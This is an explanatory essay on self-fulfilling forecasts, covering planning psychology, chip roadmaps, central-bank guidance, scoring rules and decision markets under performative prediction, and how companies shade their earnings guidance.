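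Even when a prediction changes behaviour, the change may not last until the work is done. In *Finishing on Time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) nudged some people to predict earlier finish times than others. People who predicted an earlier finish tended to start earlier, but they finished earlier mainly on tasks done in one sitting. On longer projects, the effect faded before people finished.

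A specific plan seems to help people reach a goal more than a prediction does. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls a plan an "implementation intention" if it ties an action to a situation, such as "when I have finished breakfast on Saturday, I will write the methods section". *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. Most of those studies date from before preregistration was common, so the true effect may be smaller. *Overcoming the Planning Fallacy Through Willpower* (Koole and van 't Spijker, 2000) found that students who decided when and where they would do a task made more optimistic predictions than other students. Their predictions were still less biased, because they also finished sooner.

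Telling other people about an intention can even reduce effort. In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Gollwitzer and colleagues reported that law students who were keen to become good lawyers worked less on legal cases after an experimenter had acknowledged their intention to study hard. The experiments were small, but they are a reason to doubt that publicity always motivates people. If predictions add so little to people's own effort, companies' announcements probably affect outcomes mainly by changing what other people do.

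### Moore's law and the chip industry's roadmaps

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. The prediction, now called Moore's law, began as an extrapolation by one person in the industry.

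From the early 1990s, American chipmakers used the trend to write a shared roadmap. Companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade. The roadmap covered about the next 15 years and listed what each technology would have to achieve and by when. Requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet were marked in red. Chipmakers need to coordinate because a new machine for printing circuits is useless unless the right chemicals, masks and measuring instruments are ready at the same time. Suppliers can more safely commit to years of development if they know when their customers will want the result.

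Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. The roadmaps of the mid-1990s forecast a new generation of chips every three years, but for several years companies released one every two years, partly because each wanted to beat a date that all its rivals could see.

It is harder to say how much progress the roadmaps caused. Component counts had already grown exponentially for about three decades before the first roadmap, so the roadmaps can't be the whole explanation, though Moore's prediction itself may have influenced companies during much of that time. Some of what the roadmaps forecast also didn't happen. The 2001 edition forecast that the fastest circuits on a chip would run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010. The processors on sale that year mostly ran at under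 4 gigahertz, largely because faster ones would have produced too much heat, a problem that the companies' coordination around the roadmap didn't solve.

### Central banks that forecast their own decisions

A central bank sets its own short-term interest rate, so when it publishes a forecast of that rate it is predicting its own behaviour. New Zealand's central bank has published such forecasts since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. They hope the forecasts will influence the economy. Someone taking out a five-year loan cares about interest rates over all five years, so the forecast may change how much she borrows. Her borrowing and everyone else's then affect inflation, which affects the rate the bank will want to set. A consistent forecast is therefore a fixed point, meaning a path of rates that the bank will still want to follow after people have reacted to it.

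Campbell, Evans, Fisher and Justiniano (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguish two kinds of guidance that a central bank may give about future rates. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and of how the bank will probably respond. Odyssean guidance is a promise that commits the bank to a rate it may later wish to change. It is named after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

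The same announcement can have opposite effects depending on how people understand it. Suppose a central bank says that rates will stay near zero for three years. Businesses have a reason to invest if they take this as a promise to keep credit cheap even after the economy recovers, but they may invest less if they take it as a forecast of three bad years. Campbell and colleagues found that when the Federal Reserve's statements made investors expect higher rates, private forecasters tended to predict lower unemployment. The forecasters seem to have treated the statements as news that the economy was strong, which fits Delphic guidance.

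Central banks predict their own decisions poorly beyond the next few months. *Interest Rate Forecasts* (Goodhart and Lim, 2011) found that the New Zealand central bank's forecasts were excellent for the next quarter, reasonable for the one after that, and useless from then on. In September 2011 Sweden's central bank forecast that its interest rate would rise above 3% within three years, but by October 2014 it had cut the rate to zero. In December 2021 the median policymaker at the Federal Reserve thought a rate of 0.9% would be appropriate at the end of 2022. By then inflation had surged and the rate was between 4.25% and 4.5%.

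A central bank could make its interest rate forecasts come true by setting the rates it had forecast. It usually doesn't, because circumstances outside its control have changed and the forecast rate would now harm the economy. A perfect record would suggest that the bank was putting the accuracy of its forecasts ahead of its job.

The public may mistake a forecast for a promise. During 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said that it did not expect conditions for raising interest rates to be met until 2024, but it began raising them in May 2022. Some people had relied on this conditional forecast when they took out mortgages. In November 2022 the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who regretted acting on what the bank had said.

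### Did the announcement cause the success?

To know whether an announcement helped, we need to know what would have happened without it. The formula 0.3 + 0.5*p* gives the true chance of success for any announced chance *p*, but not the chance if the company announces nothing. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes one case that fits the formula, in which an announcement moves the chance of an event part of the way towards the announced figure. If the initial chance was 60% and it moves halfway to whatever the company announces, the result is 0.3 + 0.5*p*, so announcing 60% changes nothing. But if staying silent would have had the same effect as announcing zero, the chance would have been 30%, and announcing 60% doubles it. A company that announces 60% will succeed 60% of the time in both cases, so no one can tell from its record which case applies.

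Comparing announced projects with unannounced ones can also mislead, because companies choose what to announce. Suppose a company has 20 projects, of which ten have an 80% chance of finishing on time and ten have a 40% chance. If it announces dates only for the safer ten, its announced projects will finish on time twice as often as the others, even if the announcements have no effect. A missed target doesn't prove that the announcement had no effect. Sherman's volunteers agreed much less often than they had predicted, but far more often than people who hadn't made a prediction.

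The best evidence of how announcing a completion date affects when a project finishes would come from choosing at random which dates to publish. A large company could do this with minor internal projects, but hardly any would do it with an important product. An easier method is to record a private forecast before deciding whether to announce, asking the forecaster when the project will finish if the date is announced and if it isn't. The difference shows how much the company thinks the announcement will help, though its managers may be as wrong about that as about the date.

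Results that cluster around a target can also show that people changed their behavior to reach it, provided that someone else measures the results. Allen, Dechow, Pope and Wu (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined almost ten million marathon times and found more runners finishing just under round numbers such as four hours than just over them. The runners couldn't alter their recorded times, so many of them must have adjusted their pace to beat the target.

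When a single forecast comes true, the most useful evidence of whether announcing it helped is often what people did afterward. If a company moved 40 engineers onto a product the week after it announced the release date, and the engineers say the date was the reason for the move, the announcement probably helped. The projects those engineers left may then be late, and a full account of the announcement's effects would include those delays.

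## Why rewarding accuracy can fail when the forecaster has influence

A company that wants honest release dates could pay its managers for accuracy. Subtracting the Brier penalty from one turns it into a reward:

score = 1 − (*o* − *p*)²

Here *p* is the announced probability, and *o* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

Let *q* be the chance that the forecaster thinks the event has. Her expected score is

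*q*[1 − (1 − *p*)²] + (1 − *q*)[1 − *p*²]

= 1 − *q* + 2*pq* − *p*²

= 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is the penalty for announcing something she doesn't believe, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the penalty for the event being hard to predict, and it is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. A weather forecaster can't make the weather more predictable, so she does best by being honest. Someone with influence over the event can raise her score by making it more predictable, even if that means announcing a probability she doesn't believe.

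### Changing the event to suit the forecast

Suppose a release has an even chance of being on time, and an engineer who earns this score could quietly delay it. If she announces 50%, she earns 0.75 whether or not the release is on time. If she announces 0% and then causes the delay, she earns 1, which is 0.25 more. If a score of 1 is worth $10,000, she profits from sabotage whenever it costs her less than $2,500. She could also earn 1 by announcing 100% and making sure the release is on time, but it is usually easier to break software than to guarantee that it works.

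Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worked out which proper scoring rules never reward a forecaster for harming the person who pays her. One simple way to build such a rule is to add a bonus for the good outcome. The bonus doesn't depend on *p*, so it doesn't change the incentive to be honest. In the worst case, an engineer who has announced 0 earns 1 more from a late release than from a punctual one, so a bonus of 1 for punctuality is enough to remove the temptation to delay. If she is honest, she now expects 1 + *q*², which always rises with the chance of success.

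Shi and his colleagues proved that, with *n* forecasters, a payment scheme that never rewards harm can cost the organisation about *n* times as much as one without that guarantee. This is roughly because everyone who could do damage needs a stake in success, even if only one of them knows anything useful.

Forecasts of completion dates can reward a milder kind of sabotage. A worker whose pay depends only on how close she comes to her predicted date has a reason to sit on finished work until that date. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, found the scoring rules that reward both an honest estimate and the fastest possible work. For a job that takes at most 10 days, one such rule is

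score = 100 − 20*t* + 2*td* − *d*²

where *d* is the predicted number of days and *t* the actual number. A worker who predicts four days and takes four earns 36. If she finishes in three she earns 48, so she has no reason to wait, and she would have earned 49 by predicting three. The rule also stops her and her manager from agreeing on a slow date that they can be sure of hitting. But Bacon and colleagues assume that she has no other reason to work slowly and that nobody can report a job as finished before it is.

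Most people care about what they do for reasons besides how accurate their forecasts are. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) describes a worker who must photograph a place tomorrow and says today how likely she is to do it in daylight. There is a 70% chance of sun, a 20% chance of cloud and a 10% chance of rain. To her, working in daylight is worth 10 in sun, 5 under cloud and 0 in rain, while working at night is worth 0, 5 and 8. Without a reward for accuracy, she can plan to work in daylight unless it rains, which is worth 8.8 on average.

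Suppose her reward is now ten times the quadratic score. If she keeps to that plan and announces 90%, the score adds 9.1 on average, for a total of 17.9. If she announces 100% and goes out by day even in the rain, the work is worth only 8 to her, but the score adds the full 10, for a total of 18. Her forecast is honest in both cases, but the reward has led her to go out in the rain. Oka and colleagues proved that under every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report earns the most), her best announcement matches what she then does. They also proved that what she gives up to match it can't be worth more than the largest possible reward.

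### When announcing is the only influence

A forecaster may have no power except to make the announcement. Take the earlier example, in which announcing *p* gives the event a chance of *q* = 0.3 + 0.5*p* and the only self-consistent forecast is 60%. Her expected score is

1 − *q* + 2*pq* − *p*²

= 1 − (0.3 + 0.5*p*) + 2*p*(0.3 + 0.5*p*) − *p*²

= 0.7 − 0.5*p* + 0.6*p* + *p*² − *p*²

= 0.7 + 0.1*p*

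The squares cancel, and the score rises all the way to *p* = 1.

| Announced | True chance | Cost of unpredictability | Cost of inaccuracy | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The forecaster scores best by claiming certainty about an event that will fail to happen one time in five. The exaggeration worsens her score by 0.04 because it is inaccurate, but improves it by 0.08 because it makes the event more predictable.

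The same score can also reward excessive pessimism. If the true chance is 0.2 + 0.5*p*, the self-consistent forecast is 40% and the expected score is 0.8 − 0.1*p*. The forecaster does best by announcing 0, which lowers the project's chances from 40% to 20%. The score also doesn't favour good outcomes when several forecasts are self-consistent. The newspaper that could correctly forecast a bank run at 10%, 60% or 90% would have an expected score of 0.91 at either 10% or 90%, although the 90% forecast would probably destroy the bank.

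Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Alan Chan proved that no strictly proper rule makes the honest announcement the best one, unless the event's initial chance is exactly 0, 50% or 100%. The proof covers two kinds of reaction. In the first, the chance drifts towards the announcement, as in the examples above, so forecasters exaggerate. In the second, a confident announcement makes the event less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home, so forecasters do better by moving their announcements towards 50%.

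Chan also added audits, with an expected fine that grows with the gap between the announcement and the initial chance. In the example with a self-consistent forecast of 60%, let the fine be *k*(*p* − 0.6)². The forecaster's best announcement is then 0.6 + 0.05/*k*, up to a maximum of 1. With *k* = 0.5 she announces 70%, and with *k* = 5 she announces 61%. No finite *k* brings her to 60%, because as the lie gets smaller, the fine shrinks with the square of the lie, while the benefit shrinks only in proportion to it.

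Paying the forecaster a flat fee works in this model. If she earns the same whatever happens, only the fine depends on her announcement, and she avoids it by announcing 60%. However, the auditors then need a good idea of the initial chance, and Chan concedes that a wrong forecast can look as plausible as the right one.

### How large the errors are

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never earns the highest expected score when the audience's reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves.

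The size of the error depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. Under the quadratic score, if each extra point announced moves the true chance by *a* points, the announcement with the best expected score is off by at most *a*/2. Even with a weak reaction, such as *a* = 0.2, the error can still reach 10 percentage points. A forecaster whose self-consistent forecast is 87.5% would maximize their expected score by announcing 100%, and the event's true chance would then be 90%.

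Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated reactions. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about what you get by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was at least 0.138. Because the reactions were random, these figures show what is possible but may be far from typical of real audiences.

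For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found proper scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided that the strength of people's reactions has a known limit. Their rules use exponentials. For example, a forecast of *p* could score *e*^(50*p*) × (51 − 50*p*) if the event occurs and *e*^(50*p*) × (1 − 50*p*) if it doesn't. In the main example, the forecaster would then announce 62%, and the true chance would be 61%.

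The stakes under this rule vary too widely. The penalty for the same small misreport is about 150 times as large when the true chance is 60% as when it is 50%, and it increases by the same factor again at 70%. An employer would have to risk cents on some forecasts and millions on others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every near-honest rule has this defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

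With three or more possible outcomes, such as a product appearing this quarter, next quarter or later, even extreme stakes can't guarantee an accurate forecast. For any limit on how strongly people can react to the forecast, there is some error that every proper scoring rule allows. When reactions are weak, this error shrinks only in proportion to their strength.

### Asking for a forecast under each action

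In the earlier example of a company racing a rival, no single forecast could be correct, because the company's chance was 80% if the rival relaxed and 20% if it didn't. But the company could announce both numbers with their conditions, and they would be correct however the rival reacted. A conditional forecast like this gives a probability for each way people might respond.

Boeken and colleagues proved that, if all we know is which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the announcement affects the outcome solely through the responses named in the forecast's conditions. If the announcement also makes the company's engineers work harder, the forecast needs conditions for their effort too. For a company with many audiences, the list of conditions could get very long.

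Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, rewarding accuracy may not produce them. Suppose a board wants the launch plan with the best chance of success. Plan A has a 50% chance and plan B has a 25% chance. If the board's adviser reports both numbers honestly, the board takes A and she expects an accuracy score of 0.75. If she reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the board takes B and she expects about 0.81. Her lie halves the chance of success, and because the board never tries A, nobody will find out that she lied about it.

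Boeken and colleagues adapted this example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a case in which the adviser also misreports the action people take. If the adviser honestly reports 50% and 25%, people take the 50% action, which is less predictable, and the adviser scores 0.75. If the adviser reports 40% for both, people take the action whose true chance is 25%, and the adviser scores 0.79.

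A better approach is to pay the adviser according to how well the decision turns out. If she earns 1 when the launch succeeds, steering the board to plan A gives her 0.5 on average and steering it to plan B gives her 0.25. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, studied payments that make an adviser both recommend the best action and predict its result honestly. Paying only for success doesn't ensure an honest prediction, because she would earn just as much by reporting 90% for A as by reporting 50%. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small reward for accuracy. In the launch example, adding 0.2 times the quadratic score gives her 0.65 for honesty and about 0.41 for the lie that leads to plan B. The accuracy reward has to be smaller than the difference between the plans' chances of success, so the board must know roughly how large that difference is. Her forecast for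 the rejected plan can still be wrong, as long as it is lower than her forecast for the chosen one.

Boeken and colleagues' other remedy is to stop penalizing forecasters for the outcome's unpredictability. This leaves only the penalty (*p* − *q*)², which in the 0.3 + 0.5*p* example is zero only at 60%. The employer doesn't know *q*, so it has to estimate it from repeated cases. If a forecaster announces 100% for 20 similar launches and 16 succeed, the raw penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and correcting for luck lowers it to about 0.03. The method needs at least two results under each action that occurs, so it can't score a milestone that happens once.

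### Markets that guide decisions

A decision market uses traders in place of the adviser. They buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if the launch succeeds, with separate tickets for plan A and plan B. The board chooses the plan whose tickets have the higher price and refunds all trades in the other plan's tickets.

Suppose the price of A is 50 cents, which is right, and the price of B is 10 cents, when it should be 25. A trader who knows this gains nothing by correcting B's price, because the board will choose A and refund her trades in B. But if she is the last to trade, she can push A's price down to 20 cents and buy B tickets until they cost 25, so that the board chooses B. The board then refunds her losing trades in A, and she keeps tickets worth 25 cents each, most of which cost her less. Othman and Sandholm showed that a fully informed trader who doesn't care which option the board chooses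 can profit this way by causing a worse choice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) still describes making real decisions with such markets as a hard problem.

Yiling Chen and colleagues developed one solution, in which the board chooses partly at random. For example, it might take the better-looking plan with 95% probability and the other with 5%. It divides each reward by the probability of the plan it took, which multiplies rewards by 20 if it took the unlikely plan and by about 1.05 if it took the likely one. A forecaster then expects the same reward for a given forecast however likely its plan is, so she has no reason to steer the choice. But the board must sometimes carry out a plan it thinks is worse, and forecasters must believe that it will.

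Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* avoids the random choice by making forecasters compete. If each of two advisers earns her own score minus the other's, an adviser who steers the board to a more predictable plan raises both scores and gains nothing. This method depends on the advisers having no influence except through their forecasts. In the comments on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a reader points out that a forecaster could bet on the favourite's opponent in a presidential election and bribe the favourite to drop out. A company forecasting its own research may also struggle to find a competitor who knows as much about that research.

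Large markets help when the only problem is that people react to the price. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight, the price settles close to a self-consistent forecast, because no one can move it far enough to profit from the public's reaction.

### Forecasters who want more than the score

These theorems mostly assume that the forecaster wants the highest expected score, doesn't mind risk, and knows how people will react. A company usually wants something much more valuable than a score, which changes some of the conclusions.

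Wanting an event to happen doesn't by itself make a forecast dishonest. Suppose a company will earn a billion dollars if its product works. If its forecast has no effect on whether that happens, even a tiny reward for accuracy is enough to favour honesty. The company also has no reason to wreck the product to improve its accuracy score, although an employee with little stake in the product might.

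An expert who gains from the decision her forecast leads to may have an incentive to misreport, a conflict of interest that *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) examines. Suppose a government will stockpile a drug if its maker puts the chance of an epidemic at 50% or more, and the maker believes the chance is 30%. Under the quadratic score, announcing 50% lowers the maker's expected payment by only 0.04 times the payment for a full score. If the stockpiling contract is worth $10 million to the maker, a full score would have to pay more than $250 million for the maker to do better by announcing 30%.

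Something similar happens when investors reward confidence. Let *W* be what a company would gain by raising its announced chance from 0 to 100%, with the gain growing evenly in between, and let *K* be the value of a full score. If the announcement doesn't affect the event, the company maximises *Wp* − *K*(*p* − *B*)², where *B* is its private expectation. Its best shading is

*s* = *W*/(2*K*)

If each extra percentage point brings in $1 million of investment, *W* is $100 million. To limit the shading to five points, a full score would have to be worth $1 billion, which is more than almost anyone would offer a company for an accurate forecast.

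When an announcement also helps the project, as in the 0.3 + 0.5*p* example, the company has both a scoring incentive and a commercial incentive to exaggerate. When the self-consistent forecast is below 50%, the score rewards pessimism, but a company with a valuable product will usually exaggerate anyway. The theorems about exaggeration therefore apply to companies better than the theorems about sabotage do, though commercial gain will often motivate companies more than the score.

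Rewarding honesty also can't correct a sincere mistake. The thesis students probably believed their predictions, so most of them would have given the same optimistic dates even under a perfect scoring rule. A scoring rule doesn't help either when the company grades its own forecast, because it can announce 100%, record a success and receive a full score.

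## How companies shade their earnings guidance

Most companies that forecast their own earnings seem to announce less than they expect, even though a company can often gain by exaggerating. Their shading *s*, the announced forecast minus the private expectation *B*, is usually negative.

Outsiders can't measure *s* for a single forecast because they don't know *B*, but they can look for patterns across tens of thousands of forecasts. Researchers have also asked managers directly.

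### How companies make guidance and how investors check it

*Corporate Managers’ Perspectives on Forward-Looking Guidance* (Call, Hribar and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 357 finance chiefs, investor-relations officers and other managers at US-listed companies. About 84% said their company gave some kind of guidance. Companies that did so most often forecast sales, and just under half forecast earnings per share. The process usually starts with head office adding up projections from the business units. The finance chief and the chief executive nearly always approve the result, and the board approves it at about half of companies. Most companies then publish a range, such as $1.90 to $2.10, when they report the previous quarter's results.

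Weeks or months after issuing a forecast, a company reports what it earned. The forecast has a number and a date, and auditors check the annual accounts, so anyone can calculate the error. Thousands of companies do this year after year, so guidance is probably the largest record of forecasts by people who can influence the outcome. For example, in *A Temporal Analysis of Expectation Management*, Liu and Zhang (2019) compared 38,744 quarterly forecasts by 3,677 companies with the results.

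The record for checking guidance against results is incomplete. Many companies forecast adjusted earnings, which leave out costs they consider unusual, and auditors don't vouch for those adjustments as they do for the official accounts. A widely used database had no guidance for 91 of the companies in the survey by Call and colleagues, even though their managers said they gave some. Companies can also withdraw a forecast before the results are known, as 44% of those with guidance did early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Opportunities to compare forecasts with results may also become less frequent. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) describes a proposal by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, that would let companies report results twice a year instead of every quarter.

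### What managers say they expect

Call and colleagues asked managers at companies that forecast earnings where their internal projection was likely to fall relative to the published range. Of the 120 who answered, 36% said it was very likely to be in the upper half of the range, and 24% said it was very likely to be above the top. Only about 3% chose the lower half, and another 3% chose below the bottom. The researchers add the first two figures and conclude that 60% of managers privately expect more than the midpoint. The true share may be somewhat lower, because managers rated each position separately and some may have called both very likely. But double counting can't explain why so many more managers chose the upper positions than the lower ones.

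About 95% of the managers at companies with guidance said it expressed what they expected to happen. They apparently see no conflict between forecasting and leaving themselves a margin for error.

Managers most often explained cautious guidance as leaving room for an unexpected downturn, and 46% said this fully explained it. A quarter said it was fully explained by wanting analysts, who publish their own earnings forecasts for investors, to set a number the company could beat. If earnings fell below the guidance range, 70% thought it very likely that investors would put less trust in the company's next forecast, and 56% thought a large fall in the share price very likely. Some said that staff pay depended on reaching the published number, which is another reason to publish one the company can reach.

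Managers look badly overconfident in the same survey. When asked how likely earnings were to land inside the company's first range for the period, 88% of them put the chance at 70% or higher. The surveyed companies' earnings had landed inside the range only 31% of the time. Transport Topics reported the finding under the headline *Company Earnings Guidance Is Wrong About 70% of the Time*, which groups earnings above the range with earnings below it. The table separates the two, using each company's results over the four years before the survey.

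| Manager's confidence of landing in the range | Above the range | Within it | Below it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 56% | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| 80% | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 70% | 44% | 40% | 16% |

Managers who were certain were less accurate than those who said 70%, so their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. But in most of the errors, earnings came in above the range. When the rows are weighted by the number of managers in each, earnings were above the range about 55% of the time, within it 28% and below it 17%. These companies reached at least the bottom of the range about 83% of the time, and their managers' average confidence was 85%. Some managers may have answered the question they care about, which is whether the company will avoid falling short, and if so they are better calibrated than they look.

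Call and colleagues cite a broader study by Hribar, Huseman and Melessa, which also found that about 30% of results landed in the range, but the rest were as likely to fall below it as above it. The surveyed companies were larger and more profitable than those that didn't respond, so caution may be more typical of successful companies than of companies in general, though the two studies also cover different periods.

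### The walk-down

Companies beat analysts' forecasts much more often than they miss them. About 75% of earnings surprises have been positive, according to Bloomberg figures reported by Transport Topics. Analysts revise their forecasts until shortly before the results, and companies can influence those revisions with new guidance.

In a walk-down, a company starts the year with an optimistic forecast, lowers it as the year goes on, and finally reports earnings slightly above its last forecast. For example, if management expects $1.05 a share all year and the company earns exactly that, its guidance starts above $1.05 and ends slightly below it.

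| Date | Private expectation *B* | Announced *F* | Shading *s* | Result minus forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 1.05 | 1.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| July | 1.05 | 1.06 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| November | 1.05 | 1.03 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

Management knew from the beginning what the company would earn, yet the result counts as a five-cent miss or a two-cent beat, depending on which forecast the grader uses. In the survey, more managers said it was very important to meet their most recent earnings guidance (79%) than the guidance they gave at the start of the quarter (66%).

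Other companies start with low guidance and raise it gradually. One manager told Call and colleagues that this is "how we play the game." With an internal budget of $3.00 a share, he would announce $2.90, raise the guidance a little each quarter to about $2.97, and then beat it by three cents.

The evidence for the two ends of the walk-down comes from different sets of companies. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) studied companies' first forecasts of their annual earnings in 955 cases between 1996 and 2000. On average, these forecasts came about six months before the end of the financial year and were too high. Earlier forecasts were more optimistic than later ones. Liu and Zhang studied the last forecast for each quarter and found that it was too low on average, by an amount that grew from about 0.2 cents a share in 1995 to 3.5 cents in 2014.

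The early optimism may be honest. If a manager expects earnings of $1.10 a share, announces $1.05 to be safe and then reports $1.00, her forecast was too high even though she shaded it down. Her private expectation was too high by ten cents, much as the thesis students' expectations were off by three weeks.

To measure the walk-down, Liu and Zhang counted cases in which management guided analysts down and the company then missed the analysts' original average forecast but met the revised one. The share rose from 5.5% in 1995 to 20.0% in 2014. It still rose after they adjusted for changes in the kinds of companies in the sample, which grew from 271 forecasts in the first year to 2,103 in the last. However, this measure can also count honest warnings. If orders collapse in May and the company says so, its earnings will miss the old forecast and may well meet the new one. The growing pessimism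 of the last forecasts is better evidence of shading, because honest warnings should be about right on average.

Analysts have made the walk-down easier by following companies' guidance more often. In 1995, 28% of them revised their forecasts in the direction of new guidance within a month, and by 2014 the figure was 64%. Following downward guidance added little accuracy by then, since it was closer to the result than an analyst's own earlier forecast 51% of the time, compared with 72% in 1995. Liu and Zhang suspect that some analysts knowingly help managers, partly because their banks want the companies' business. Their main evidence is that analysts became more willing to follow guidance especially at companies with a record of guiding too low. But a rule that took effect in 2000 stopped companies from privately tipping off favoured analysts, which probably made public guidance matter more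 to all analysts.

Companies benefit from slightly beating analysts' forecasts. Liu and Zhang cite research by Bartov, Givoly and Hayn, who found that shares of companies that met or beat forecasts earned higher returns, and by Skinner and Sloan, who found that investors punish a miss more than they reward a success. If missing by a cent lowers the share price more than beating by a cent raises it, a company that is unsure of its earnings does better to set its guidance a few cents low. It can also use its accounting to close a small gap between earnings and forecasts, but Liu and Zhang think that stricter rules after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s made this harder and pushed companies towards managing expectations.

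### When outsiders can't tell

If a company with very steady earnings issues a forecast far from the actual result, investors will suspect that it knew the forecast was wrong. A company with volatile earnings can more plausibly say it made an honest mistake. Rogers and Stocken therefore expected more bias where earnings are hard to predict. They combined five measures of that difficulty, including disagreement among analysts and variation in the analysts' past errors.

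Some companies have a reason to mislead in a particular direction. Managers of a company close to bankruptcy may want to persuade shareholders that recovery is near and that current management should stay. Companies in industries where a few firms make most of the sales tend to have high profits to protect, so they may want to look less profitable to potential competitors. The forecasts studied were consistent with both motives. When earnings were hard to predict, financially distressed companies made more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, and companies in concentrated industries made more pessimistic forecasts than those in more competitive industries.

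The result for distressed companies also has an innocent explanation. Their managers may sincerely believe in the recovery plan, and their forecasts can miss by more when the business is less predictable. The measure of difficulty can't separate sincere optimism from deliberate shading, because earnings that outsiders find hard to predict are usually hard for managers to predict too.

The result for concentrated industries fits poorly with what managers say. In a survey by Call and colleagues, 93% of respondents said that keeping competitors out of their market did not explain cautious guidance, and nobody said that it fully did. Call and colleagues point out that managers might not admit to this motive. The motive may also matter in only a few industries, in which case a survey of all kinds of companies would hardly detect it.

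### How investors respond

Investors correct for some of the bias. Rogers and Stocken used each company's circumstances to predict how biased its forecast was likely to be, then checked whether share prices moved as if investors had made the same prediction. When a company forecast higher earnings than analysts expected, its shares rose less if its circumstances suggested exaggeration. Investors seem to have adjusted fully, since prices did not correct further over the next 30 trading days.

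Investors were more trusting when a company forecast less than analysts expected. They took the bad news at face value at first, and prices corrected for the likely bias only over the following weeks. But the bad-news forecasts were no more reliable than the good-news ones. They were too high by an average of 1.8% of the share price, compared with 1.5% for the good-news forecasts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the companies that forecast bad news seem to have disclosed only part of it.

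Since then, companies have published almost 90% of their forecasts together with their latest earnings, which gives managers a chance to use the forecast to temper investors' reaction to the earnings. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues studied almost 30,000 such forecasts from 2001 to 2019 in *Do Managers Bias Earnings Forecasts in Response to Current Earnings Surprises?* They found that about 71% of the forecasts issued with disappointing earnings were too high, and 58% of those issued with very good earnings were too low, perhaps because managers didn't want investors to expect the same again.

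Barrero found that managers extrapolated too much from recent news in their confidential sales forecasts. Public earnings forecasts err in the opposite direction, which suggests that at least part of their bias is shading rather than an honest belief that a surprising quarter, good or bad, is a fluke. The comparison is imperfect because sales growth isn't the same as earnings and the companies differ. Baginski and colleagues also found more bias among managers who had more to fear for their careers and more freedom to bias a forecast without detection. Investors didn't fully see through these forecasts at first, but they did as later news arrived.

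### What American law leaves punishable

Until 1973 the SEC banned forecasts from company filings because it doubted that market forces would keep managers truthful. Investors wanted the information, so the SEC changed its policy, and in 1979 it gave companies some protection from lawsuits over incorrect forecasts in their filings. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 extended this protection, known as a safe harbour, to other forward-looking statements. Opponents called it a "license to lie", according to Rogers and Stocken.

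The safe harbour protects a listed company from investor lawsuits over a statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It also protects the company if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading. Many courts require only one of these conditions, so good warnings can protect even a forecast that the speaker privately doubted. But a warning that orders *might* fall offers little protection if they have already fallen.

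A company can still be liable for a false statement about the present or past, such as a claim that a customer has signed a contract. It can also be liable for a forecast it knew was false and published without proper warnings, and in serious cases the managers responsible can face criminal charges. The safe harbour doesn't limit SEC enforcement or cover a company's initial public offering.

To win a case about a knowingly false forecast, investors need evidence of *B*, what the speaker believed. An internal budget or an email can provide it, but most shading isn't so well documented. Companies also worry much more about being sued for positive shading than for negative shading, since shareholders rarely sue after a pleasant surprise. Managers who give guidance don't seem very worried about either. Only 9% of them told Call and colleagues that they were very concerned about guidance leading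 to lawsuits, compared with 47% of managers whose companies give none. The gap may exist because the companies most exposed to lawsuits chose not to give guidance.

### Different audiences

Whether a company shades its guidance up or down depends on who is listening and what they will do with the number. A listed company that forecasts next quarter's earnings will face the same analysts and shareholders in three months, who will compare the result with the forecast. It gains little from a high forecast and loses a lot if it misses, so it usually shades down. If its survival is in doubt, its managers may not be around for many more quarters, and an optimistic forecast becomes more attractive.

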